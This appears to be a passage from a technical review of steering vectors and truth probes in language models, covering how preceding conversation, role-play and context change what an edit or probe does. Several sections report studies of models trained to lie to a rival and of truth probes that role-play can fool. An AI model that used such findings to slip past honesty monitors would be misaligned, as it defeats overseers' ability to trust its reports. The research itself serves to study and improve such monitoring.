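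The questions came from three benchmarks: BBH (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (school and professional subjects). For the professor cue, two of the models compare as follows:

| | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, BBH and GPQA vectors | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Cosine, BBH and MMLU vectors | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Cosine, GPQA and MMLU vectors | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Rise in mentions on BBH, own vector | 10 points | about 0 |
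| Rise in mentions on GPQA, own vector | 6 points | 5 points |
| Rise in mentions on MMLU, own vector | 26 points | about 0 |

In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector also increased mentions on MMLU, although it was nearly at right angles to MMLU's own vector. In Qwen, all three vectors were partly similar, but they had little effect. The largest change, 5 points on GPQA, is within sampling error for 136 questions.

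Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each vector, which complicates the comparison. In Gemma-3 12B, they used layer 3 for BBH and layer 10 for MMLU. The layers in between transform the BBH vector, so by layer 10 it may be closer to the MMLU vector than the cosine similarity suggests.

Another comparison avoids this problem by using a single layer. The researchers also constructed vectors by direct optimisation, adjusting a vector step by step until it made chosen sentences likely. For the professor cue on GPQA, these optimised vectors were almost exactly at right angles to the difference vectors. On MMLU, all four construction methods raised mentions by 24 to 28 points. But the researchers measured the angles on GPQA, where the effect in Gemma-3 12B was small, and found the clear effects on MMLU. Concluding that different directions had the same strong effect therefore requires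 assuming that the MMLU vectors were also at right angles.

If vectors at right angles all have similar effects, almost any vector of that length might make Gemma-3 12B mention the cue. The study's list of experiments does not include a control using a random vector of the same length, which would test this. Tripling the strength left the effect on MMLU almost unchanged, at 26 to 28 points. The effect may have reached its maximum at the lowest strength, or it may depend little on the vector's direction. But 29% of the MMLU responses started mentioning the cue and only 3% stopped, so the vector did more than scramble the reasoning at random.

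### What agreement between directions predicts

These mismatches are less puzzling once one separates an edit's direction from the recipient's sensitivity to it. For a small edit e, the change in an output score is approximately

g · e

where g lists how strongly the score responds to each number in the recipient's state. Suppose that the score is the sum of the first two numbers in a state of three. The edits (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are at right angles, but both raise the score by 2. The edits (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.82, and neither changes the score at all.

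When the cosine between a transferred edit u and the recipient's own edit v is close to 1 and their lengths match, the two edits must have nearly the same effect. Their effects differ by g · (u − v), which cannot exceed the length of g times the length of u − v. So if the recipient's own edit does nothing, the transferred edit will also do almost nothing.

The cosines in Qwen, 0.33 to 0.46, were too low to guarantee even this. At those values, two edits of equal length differ by slightly more than that length. Braun and colleagues' measure is more useful because it compares the differences within a dataset, which indicates whether one average can replace the changes that individual questions need.

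A low cosine similarity between two edit vectors doesn't guarantee that an edit will transfer or that it will fail. The BBH vector worked on MMLU despite its low cosine, but that isn't evidence that the two benchmarks share a direction. Vectors with a low cosine can still share a component, which is why some methods split a direction into shared and context-specific parts.

In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the effect of the recipient's own vector predicted the effect of a transferred vector better than the transferred vector's effect on its donors' benchmark did. Across benchmarks and models, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22, respectively. The higher figure is inflated because both effects came from the same test questions, but the correlation was still 0.75 when the researchers measured them on separate halves of the questions.

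## Does the preceding text change what an edit does?

Earlier text can change what an edit does, and in at least one conversation it reversed the effect. The main evidence comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tracked how Gemma 3 27B represents right and wrong answers as a conversation goes on. A direction that separated the two at the start often ranked wrong answers above right ones by the end, but only for questions on the conversation's topic.

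### The margin score

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions for which "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They trained a linear classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The classifier's weights w define a "factuality" direction. The researchers then applied this direction, unchanged, to answers that came after a conversation.

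The classifier gives an answer with hidden state z the score w · z + b. The margin adds up the gaps between right and wrong answers:

margin = sum over questions of [score of right answer − score of wrong answer]

= sum over questions of w · [z(right) − z(wrong)]

The bracket in the last line is an edit that turns a wrong answer into a right one while the preceding text stays the same. The margin therefore measures how far these edits go along a fixed direction. Anything the conversation adds equally to both answers cancels, so the additive hypothesis predicts the same margin at every turn.

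Suppose the right answer to a question scores 4 and the wrong one −2, a margin of 6. If a conversation lowers both scores by 3, the margin is still 6. If the scores become −3 and 2, the margin is −5, and the classifier now classifies the wrong answer as the right one.

### Opposite day

A short prompt reversed the margin. In it, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample questions followed, with answers such as "the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun." After these examples, wrong answers to new science questions scored higher than right ones. A direction for ethical answers also flipped. Both results held in Qwen3 14B, but with more noise.

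The obvious explanation is that the direction had all along tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, rather than the truth. With no earlier text, the expected answer is also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a stricter classifier on the general questions, both with no earlier text and after the opposite-day prompt, and always labelled the answers by their truth. The resulting direction has to rank right answers above wrong ones even when the prompt calls for wrong ones.

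### Conversations, arguments and stories

The stricter direction still flipped in two longer conversations. One was a published dialogue about whether a chatbot is conscious. In the other, the assistant explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither of them, and the researchers inserted the text as though it had. The model's answers changed as follows:

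| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% right | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The general margin was stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where the classifier did best on general questions, including after the conversation. But the topic margin became negative at nearly every layer where the classifier worked at all. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed hardly any.

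The margin flipped in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness dialogue and let Gemma write the replies itself.

The changes could also reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin rose and fell depending on which chatbot the model was playing. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user announced an evaluation and the assistant criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then recovered considerably but did not rise above zero.

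Stories moved the margin much less than conversations did. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions on that topic barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. The margin seems to flip only when the assistant adopts the claims as its own, not whenever the content is unusual, although two stories are a small sample.

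### One vector at different turns

In these experiments, the researchers recorded the model's state after it had given its answer, so they could not test whether the direction influenced the answer. To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer. With no earlier text, adding this direction made the model say "yes" more often to questions about chakras and about consciousness. After the full chakras conversation, adding it made the model say "no" more often to the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, adding it still made the model say "yes" more often.

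The effect of a small edit is approximately g · e, where e is the edit and g is the sensitivity. After the chakras conversation, e was the same, but g · e changed sign. This may be because the researchers again fitted the direction using opposite-day prompts, where the true answer and the expected answer differ, so the vector may encode "the true answer is yes" rather than "say yes". A model playing a role that contradicts the facts might turn that signal into a "no". This could happen without any change in how the model represents the true answer, but it does not explain why the consciousness conversation had no such effect.

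Steering can also become less successful over a conversation without any such reversal. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards one of five concepts throughout 20-turn conversations. With a standard difference vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. The model can draw on the stored keys and values of steered replies when it generates later ones, so side effects can build up even if the vector's immediate effect stays the same. An instruction in the system prompt also became less successful, dropping from 91% to 71%.

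### A changed representation or a misnamed direction?

The margins may have flipped because the conversation changed how the model represents truth, or because the direction had always tracked something else, such as the answer that fits the current role. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in what the model knows. The quick swings in the scripted argument support role-play, but they fit both explanations of the flipped margins, because a role could affect either the model's representation of truth or only its representation of what to say.

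*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how easily a direction can be mislabeled. A model learned to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on ally trials cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, because the two are always the same. If it tracks the prescribed answer, it will rank the true values backwards on rival trials, where the two are always opposite. In a Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained on allies ranked a random 1 above a random 0 in only 0.6% of comparisons on rival trials (chance is 50%). A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the bit perfectly, so the information was still there.

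The prompt stated the bit, so this second probe may have just read a copy of it. In another version, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 but perfect in deeper layers, which makes copying an unlikely explanation.

The stricter direction of Lampinen and colleagues also comes from mixed training, but the mixture separates truth from only one alternative. For a true answer to a question on the topic, three candidate labels would compare like this:

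| Preceding text | Is it true? | Does the prompt call for it? | Does the current role hold it to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chakras conversation | Yes | No | No |

On opposite day, the assistant presumably still knows the real answer and inverts it. The last column therefore agrees with the truth in both training conditions, so we cannot tell from the training data whether the direction tracks that column or the truth. The two differ only in the conversation, where the direction flipped.

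Evidence from personas suggests that probes can often still read truth from a model during role-play. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave models system prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They inserted both true and false answers after the same system prompt, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the character. Several earlier probes did worse than chance. One reason seems to be that they tracked obedience to instructions. In a separate test, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes rated a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful.

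von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, together with questions that the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly. This resembles the opposite-day training. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe ranked true answers above the characters' false ones in 97.6% of comparisons, and it never fell below 90% in Gemma 3 27B, the model that flipped in the chakras conversation.

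This counts against the idea that role-play generally reverses a model's representation of truth. It also makes the flip in the chakras conversation harder to explain, because a probe with similar training did not follow the characters' beliefs. But the tests differed. One line in a system prompt defined the characters, whereas in the conversations the assistant had made the unusual claims over several turns. The probe also read whole sentences at the end of a reply instead of a single "Yes" or "No". Von Klinski and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

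Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found little change when they had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. Prompted to be Darwin, the model might assert that the aether transmits light waves. Truth probes scored such period beliefs only slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same subjects. The same was true when up to 32 biographical questions and answers suggested the character without naming it. However, they applied the probes to statements in the user's turn, which the model was not asserting. That may matter, since stories had much less effect than conversations.

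A direct test would be to train a classifier on topic questions from before and after a conversation, then apply it to new topic questions at both points. If one direction separated right from wrong answers at both points, the truth could still be read from the representation, and the original direction would have been mislabeled. If no such direction existed, the representation would probably have changed. Lampinen and colleagues trained only on general questions, so their results do not show which is the case.

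In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) asked four models to support or refute a statement. They computed the difference vector, which was the state for the true response minus the state for the false one, both with and without a relevant passage, rather than keeping one direction fixed. The passage turned the vector by almost 90 degrees in early layers. The angle was smallest in the middle layers but never reached zero. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did.

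The experiment shows that the effect of an edit from refuting to supporting the same statement depends on the passage before it. Despite the name "truth vector", these angles provide little information about truth. The vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and the reverse for a false one. The passage doesn't change whether the statement is true, so switching the statement's label between true and false would flip both vectors and leave the angle between them the same.

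### How context moves each word

An edit holds the context fixed and changes the concept. One can also hold the concept fixed and change the context, which is what Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, did for about 1,000 words. They put each word into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five prompts that asked for its category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word is its state in one of these prompts minus its state in the neutral one:

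D(w) = Z(w, new context) − Z(w, neutral context)

Under the additive hypothesis, D would be the same for every word. Hu and colleagues studied 23 models from six families (Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia), none of them tuned to follow instructions, and found that D varied from word to word. They report that no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variance in displacements.

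That figure understates how similar the displacements are, because variance measures differences from the mean and so leaves out any shift that all the words share. Another of their statistics, the typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction, includes this shift. It was about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would give about 90, so context moves words partly in a shared direction and partly in individual ones. If all displacements had the same length, these angles would imply that the shared shift makes up at least 40 to 60% of their total squared length.

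The individual part is partly predictable from properties of the word. In the four models that Hu and colleagues analysed in detail, displacements of abstract words deviated more from the average direction than those of concrete words, with correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. Concreteness had no consistent relation to the length of the displacement. Length depended more on how many close neighbours a word had in meaning, and words with more neighbours moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). These relations are modest, since a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in ranks.

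The displacements also follow similar patterns in different models. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the words and predicted each one's displacement in one model as a weighted average of the remaining words' displacements in that model. The weights came from a second model. For example, if "canoe" and "raft" moved in similar directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the displacement of "raft" in Llama-3.1-8B counted heavily towards the prediction for "canoe".

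This predicted which words would move furthest, and part of the direction in which each departed from the average. It worked in Llama, Ministral and Gemma at all three depths tested, while shuffled weights gave results near zero. Among the models with an MMLU score, which excludes the Pythia family, a model's similarity to the displacements in Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with its score but only at 0.31 with its size. If word and context interact this regularly, researchers might be able to correct an edit for its new context. Hu and colleagues did not try this, and they ran no steering experiments.

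### When both ends of an edit move together

Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that relations between concepts hardly depend on context. In their object-naming experiment, the context was the set of worked examples before each description. Besides the tables of similarities, they compared the difference vectors themselves. For the same two concepts, the average cosine between the differences in two contexts was 0.84 when the contexts had 1 and 120 examples, and 0.97 when they had 24 and 120.

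For edits of equal length, these cosines mean that an edit from one context would miss its target in the other by about 57% of its length with a single example and about 23% with 24 examples. Transfer would therefore be far from exact with a single example and quite good with 24.

The two findings are compatible because a displacement affects an edit only if it differs between the edit's two ends. For two words v and w,

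edit in new context − edit in neutral context

= [Z(w, new) − Z(v, new)] − [Z(w, neutral) − Z(v, neutral)]

= D(w) − D(v)

A shift that both words share cancels, however large it is. What remains matters more when the two words are close together. Suppose that a context moves two distant words as follows:

| | Neutral context | New context | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "canoe" | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
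| "sofa" | (10, 0) | (14, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Edit from "canoe" to "sofa" | (10, 0) | (10, −6) | |

The displacements point in quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.28, but the cosine between the two edits is 0.86. If "sofa" had started at (2, 0) and moved by the same displacement, the edit would have changed from (2, 0) to (2, −6), and the cosine between the edits would have been only 0.32. The preceding text should therefore change the direction of edits between near-synonyms more than that of edits between very different things, unless the near-synonyms also move more alike.

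The choice of contexts probably matters too. Hu and colleagues prompted for different aspects of a word, which could lead a model to move "canoe" and "sofa" differently. Xu and colleagues always used the task of naming the object and changed only the examples. Their objects were also all concrete, and the displacements of concrete words differed least from the average.

The same algebra describes the flipped margins. In the example with scores of 4 and −2, the conversation moved the right answer by −7 and the wrong one by +4 along the factuality direction. The difference between these shifts, −11, was larger in magnitude than the original gap of 6, so the margin changed sign. For general questions, the two answers must have moved by nearly the same amount. Within the same conversation, an edit from a wrong answer to a right one would thus keep its component along that direction for a question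 about sound in a vacuum, but the component would have to change sign for a question about chakras.

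## What does a failed transfer show?

A failed transfer is evidence that a model represents an attribute differently in two contexts only if the failure has no simpler cause. The donors may have differed in more than the attribute, or the researchers may have misidentified the attribute. The edit may have been too weak or in the wrong place, the unedited text may still have supplied the old value, or the test may have missed a real change. A few extra runs can usually distinguish these faults because each affects the results differently.

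### Place, strength and test

If the ceiling is low, as it is in the full-attention model trained on artificial sequences, a failed transfer isn't evidence about whether the vectors transfer, so it makes sense to check the ceiling first.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an edit's location and strength matter in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in several rewrites, and selected the rewrites that turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then moved the hidden state at the last token of the rewritten prompt towards the state for the original question. Each vector came from the recipient's own question, so a failure could not be due to differences between donors and recipients.

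To compare layers, they added vectors of equal length at six of the model's 64 layers in 72 such cases. They recorded how many answers became right and how much the right answer's lead grew, meaning its raw score minus that of the best wrong answer:

| Layer | Share of the full difference covered | Average growth in lead | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0.02 | 2.8% |
| 48 | 34% | 0.04 | 1.4% |
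| 50 | 24% | 0.16 | 4.2% |
| 52 | 18% | 0.27 | 8.3% |
| 54 | 12% | 0.47 | 9.7% |
| 56 | 9% | 0.42 | 6.9% |

At layer 40, the vector had almost no effect, even though it covered half of the difference between the two states. Its effect was about 20 times larger at layer 54, where it covered only 12% of the difference. Even the full difference would probably have done little at layer 40, so strengthening an edit does not make up for applying it at the wrong layer.

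By contrast, when an edit is in the right place but too weak, strengthening it corrects more answers. In 187 failed cases at layer 54, edits covering a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the difference corrected 18%, 51%, 69% and 81% of the answers. The average lead grew by 1.1, 2.3, 3.5 and 4.8, almost in proportion to the strength. Increasing the strength does not help if the direction is wrong. In the 72 cases, the question's own vector corrected 51% of the answers at half strength, while random vectors of the same length corrected 3%.

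The lead is also a more sensitive measure than the number of right answers. In the comparison of layers, it clearly separated layer 54 from layer 52, but the number of corrected answers did not. An edit that seems to fail may therefore have an effect that is too small to change the number of right answers.

The layout of the test can also affect the result. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues repeated each question with its options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that made the model fail in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. If an edit fails in one layout and succeeds in the others, the layout is more likely than the vector to have caused the failure.

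### What the unedited positions contribute

An edit changes the state at one position or a few, whereas changing the input changes everything that depends on it. Let s(z, r) be the score of the new answer when the edited position has the state z and the rest of the computation is r. With an asterisk for the values that the changed input would produce, the full effect splits exactly into two parts:

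s(z∗, r∗) − s(z, r)

= [s(z∗, r) − s(z, r)] + [s(z∗, r∗) − s(z∗, r)]

The first bracket is the effect of the ceiling intervention, and the second is the effect of everything else.

Changing the rest first, as Hu and colleagues do in their appendix, can give different shares. Suppose the score is z × r, where z goes from 1 to 3 and r goes from 1 to 2. The full effect is 6 − 1 = 5. Changing z first contributes 2 and leaves 3 for the rest. Changing r first contributes 1 and leaves 4 for z. A position therefore has no unique share of the effect, but changing z first describes what an edit can achieve, because the recipient keeps its old text.

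The second bracket was far from zero in Qwen3-32B. For 601 rewrites of questions from a reading and logic benchmark, the full rewrite changed the lead by 1.15 on average, ignoring the sign. Putting the rewrite's last-token state into the original question's run at layer 54 changed it by 0.90. The two effects differed by 0.39 on average, so even a perfect edit at that position would have missed the full rewrite's effect by about a third of its average size.

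Two layers earlier, at layer 52, changing only the last-token state, where the edit was made, moved the lead by 0.54, while changing the rest of the computation moved it by 0.78. The model was presumably still bringing information from earlier in the text into the last-token state.

Researchers can test whether unedited positions caused a failure by editing more positions or blocking the model's access to the old text. If the same vector then works, its direction was right and the old value was overriding it. Blocking can also remove information the model needs for the task, as it did in Mistral-Small-3.2, so researchers have to measure the ceiling again with the same text blocked.

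### When the donors differ in more than the concept

Averaging over donor pairs does not remove an unwanted difference that appears in every one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning but mainly encoded a preference for one answer.

The models had to judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise. For example, if the premise is that Alice is a friend of Bob, the conclusion that Bob is a friend of Alice should be labeled "entailment". If the premise is that Alice is married to Bob, the conclusion that Alice is married to herself should be labeled "contradiction". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" to almost every question, so it got nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

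Yuan and Vlachos took the model's mean state at layer 13 of 16 on problems it got right and subtracted its mean state on problems it got wrong. The two sets of problems also had different correct labels, so the resulting vector could represent a label rather than sound reasoning. When the researchers added the vector only to contradiction problems, accuracy rose from 0 to 100%, but a model that always answered "contradiction" would get the same score.

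The cross-rule test applies the same vector to rules that the model already handles well. A vector that improved reasoning should not change those answers, but one that made the model prefer "contradiction" should make them less accurate. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly labelled 298 of 500 entailments as contradictions. The test needs problems that use the same labels, because trivia questions, which don't have "contradiction" as a possible answer, would not have revealed the fault.

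Two further checks support the same conclusion. Adding a constant to the label's raw score, without changing the hidden states, gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. The vector kept its full effect when the researchers added it only at the token where the model wrote its label, and had no effect when they added it only during the written reasoning.

Some details remain unclear. By the published formula, the vector points from contradictions towards entailments, so adding it should have favoured "entailment". The paper's text also states that no strength fixed the contradictions without spoiling the entailments, but its table lists 100% accuracy on the full mixture at strengths from 0.25 to 1, with a collapse only at 1.5. Even if the table is right, the vector could still be just a preference for one label. Adding a constant bonus for "contradiction" can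 sort both kinds of problem correctly if the model already scores that label slightly higher on real contradictions than on entailments. The original failure would then have come from a badly placed threshold, and the model's ability to tell the two apart would have been largely intact.

Hu and colleagues separated the label from the content more directly, by taking donors from other questions with the same correct letter. They edited the output of one attention block in cases where a rewrite had made the model fail. The question's own correction restored the right answer in 16 of 37 cases. Corrections from other questions with the same letter did so in 10 of 148 trials, and random vectors never did. The letter alone therefore cannot explain most of the effect. But when they replaced the block's output with its output from a prompt that listed the options in a different order, the model chose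 the letter that was correct in that other prompt in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 without the replacement. These replacements were typically about five times as large as the questions' own corrections, so their size may explain part of the result.

The best remedy is to build pairs in which the unwanted difference cannot recur. Wang and colleagues gave both clue lists some of the same words and discarded lists that contained the answer or a near-synonym. To check for a general preference, they also added each vector to unrelated sentences. The judge's average score was 0.18 for these sentences and 0.66 for sentences that called for the source word, so the vector for "bank" did more than make "bank" more likely everywhere.

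Misidentifying the attribute a vector changes can produce a similar pattern even when the contrast is clean. Zhou's vector from "Alice" to "Bob", for example, actually encoded a move between positions in a list. Detecting this error requires cases where the name and position descriptions call for different edits, such as lists with the facts rearranged. If choosing among the existing vectors by the new description restores transfer, the original description was wrong. The problem was the contrast if transfer returns only with better-matched donors.

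### Separating shared and context-specific directions

If edits work only in their own context even though the donors are well matched and the attribute is correctly identified, the model may encode the concept differently in each context. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), which splits a concept's direction into a part that all contexts share and a remainder for each context.

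CARE starts with hidden states h, each labelled with an attribute value y (0 or 1) and a context c. It fits one vector w₀ for all contexts and one vector w_c for each context. It then removes from each w_c the component that lies along w₀:

remainder for c = w_c − [(w_c · w₀) / (w₀ · w₀)] w₀

The remainder is at right angles to w₀. CARE rescales both to length 1, which gives the shared direction u₀ and the remainder u_c, and scores a state by

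score = u₀ · h + u_c · h + b

where b is a constant. A standard function turns the score into a probability that y is 1. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

λ₁ × average of ℓ(u₀ · h + u_c · h + b, y)

+ λ₂ × average of ℓ(u_c · h, y)

+ λ₃ × penalty

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the predicted probability of the true value is high, and each average weights all contexts equally. The first term trains the two parts together. The second trains each remainder to predict the attribute by itself, so that it stays relevant. The optional penalty can be the variance of the shared direction's loss across contexts, which encourages that direction to work equally well in all of them.

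Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The contexts were simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95% of singular subjects were simple and 95% of plural subjects had a relative clause, so a probe could score about 95% by detecting only the clause. One test set kept this correlation, and another reversed it.

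They also used each direction as an edit to change the verb, for example from "is" to "are". After the edit, they divided the probability of the original verb by that of the other verb. The verb ratio in this table is the geometric mean of the results over the test sentences. A ratio below 1 means the edit made the model prefer the other verb.

| Model and direction | Probe accuracy, same correlation | Probe accuracy, reversed | Verb ratio, same correlation | Verb ratio, reversed |
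|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, difference of means | 93% | 6% | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2, ordinary linear probe | 94% | 31% | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2, CARE shared | 100% | 83% | 6.50 | 9.25 |
| GPT-2, CARE shared plus remainder | 100% | 84% | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| Ministral-3B, difference of means | 93% | 6% | 11.5 | 0.27 |
| Ministral-3B, ordinary linear probe | 93% | 7% | 35.3 | 57.9 |
| Ministral-3B, CARE shared | 99% | 79% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
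| Ministral-3B, CARE shared plus remainder | 93% | 6% | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The difference of means scored almost exactly what a clause detector would score, but the shared direction's accuracy of about 80% on the reversed set shows that the two contexts do have a common direction for number. The donors' correlation had hidden this direction, and without CARE one might have concluded that it did not exist.

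The remainder was less reliable. In Ministral, adding it reduced accuracy on the reversed set from 79% to 6%. A likely reason is that each context had mostly one label in training, so its remainder could push every sentence in that context towards that label. That would again be contamination, in the part of the direction meant to capture context-specific encoding. In GPT-2, however, the shared direction could not change the verb on its own but came much closer with the remainder added.

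The difference of means changed the verb best on the reversed set in GPT-2, even though it misclassified nearly every subject's number. The ratio also depends on how strongly the model preferred the original verb before the edit, which may vary between test sets. Across all 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test set, one of CARE's two directions had the highest probe accuracy in 28 and the lowest ratio in 19. The difference of means had the lowest ratio in the other 11.

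The shared direction also transferred to a safety benchmark absent from training, where it separated harmful from harmless prompts with 80% accuracy. The best method other than CARE reached 67%. Adding the remainder to the shared direction reduced its accuracy to 65%.

### Swapping the remainders

CARE always produces a remainder with the same length as the shared direction, so the combined direction is always 45 degrees from the shared one. Because this happens even if every context encodes the concept identically, a remainder is not evidence of context-specific encoding.

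Karlekar and colleagues therefore measure what happens when each context receives another context's remainder:

swap cost = score with the correct remainder − score with the swapped remainder

The remainders are interchangeable if the swap cost is near zero, while a large swap cost means the remainder contains something that matters in its own context.

They checked this measure on artificial data with a right answer they had chosen. They used real GPT-2 activations as background noise and added an attribute in four ways. The measure was close to zero when only a shared direction carried the attribute, and positive but modest when the contexts also had informative parts of their own. It was large when those parts partly opposed the shared direction, and also when the two contexts had conflicting directions with no useful shared part.

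In the first of these cases, the swap cost stayed near zero even though the contexts also differed in a way that was irrelevant to the attribute but correlated with it during training. So the measure can distinguish contamination from context-specific encoding, at least when the data has the additive form that CARE assumes. The published swap costs are differences in probe accuracy. To explain a failed edit, one would compute the same difference for the edit's effect on the output, using donors in which attribute and context are uncorrelated.

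### Different vectors can have the same effect

A failed transfer also depends on which vector the researchers happened to find. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that a model's behaviour cannot single out one vector as the true one. For a small edit v, the change in the output scores is approximately

change = J v

where J is a table of how strongly each output score responds to each number in the hidden state. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that J v₀ = 0, then

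J (v + v₀) = J v + J v₀ = J v

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the outputs unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. They can even point in broadly opposite directions. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.6.

The argument requires directions with no effect, which may not exist because a model has far more output scores than numbers in a hidden state. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier evidence that large models respond to fewer directions than their states contain. In practice, a direction with a very weak effect would be enough.

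Their experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible change. When they tried 50 random directions for each trait, the average change exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. The random vectors had a fixed length of 1, so the changes may have been small partly because the vectors were short.

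They also compared each difference vector with the direction along which the same hidden states varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors' trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two vectors with no effect would also have similar scores. The sign of the direction of greatest variation is also arbitrary, and flipping it would reverse the effect of a small edit.

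J depends on the recipient's state, and this affects transfer. Suppose the output score is the first number in context c, and the first number minus the second in context d. The edits (2, 0) and (2, 3) both raise the score by 2 in c, so measuring the score there can't distinguish them. In d, (2, 0) still raises the score by 2, but (2, 3) lowers it by 1. Researchers who had found only (2, 3) would have seen a failed transfer, even though (2, 0) would have transferred perfectly. Testing in several contexts narrows the choice of vectors but may still leave more than one.

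### What a successful transfer can hide

Success can be misleading too, especially when the prompts are nearly identical. A leave-one-context-out edit leaves out only the part of the context that the researchers chose to vary. In every other respect, it is still a same-context edit, so if donors and recipients share their wording, an interaction between attribute and wording causes no error. Christensen and colleagues say that shared wording probably contributed to their high success rates. A harder test would change the language, the wording and everything else in the context at once.

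Having few possible answers can also inflate the success rate. If an edit only makes the model switch from its original answer to a random other one, it produces the target answer with probability 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers. That is 100% for two answers, 33% for four and 11% for ten. Zhou used lists of four facts for this reason. A matched random control may not reveal the problem, because a random vector often leaves the original answer unchanged.

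An edit of this kind erases the old value without supplying the new one. To separate the two effects, let F̄ be the average of F over all values of the attribute:

F(f∗) − F(f) = [F(f∗) − F̄] + [F̄ − F(f)]

The second bracket removes the old value and is the same for every target. If adding it alone produces the target as often as the full edit does, the rest of the edit contributed nothing. With only two values, F̄ lies halfway between them and the brackets are identical, so this test requires at least three values. Another option is to start from a prompt that never specified the attribute, so there is no old value to remove, as in the installation tests of Christensen and colleagues.

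Even transfer to a different model can look more successful than it is. Yuan and Vlachos fitted a linear map between the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-3.5-9B and used it to transfer their vector between the two models. Qwen's accuracy rose from 6% to 97%. They conclude that the late layers of both models represent the answer labels in similar ways, not that the models share a reasoning mechanism. A vector built the same way raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy to between 94 and 100%, but individual outputs showed that it had mostly made the model give its answer in the required format.

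### Matching failures to causes

Several faults can occur together, so it is best to fix the place, the strength and the test before drawing conclusions about the vector.

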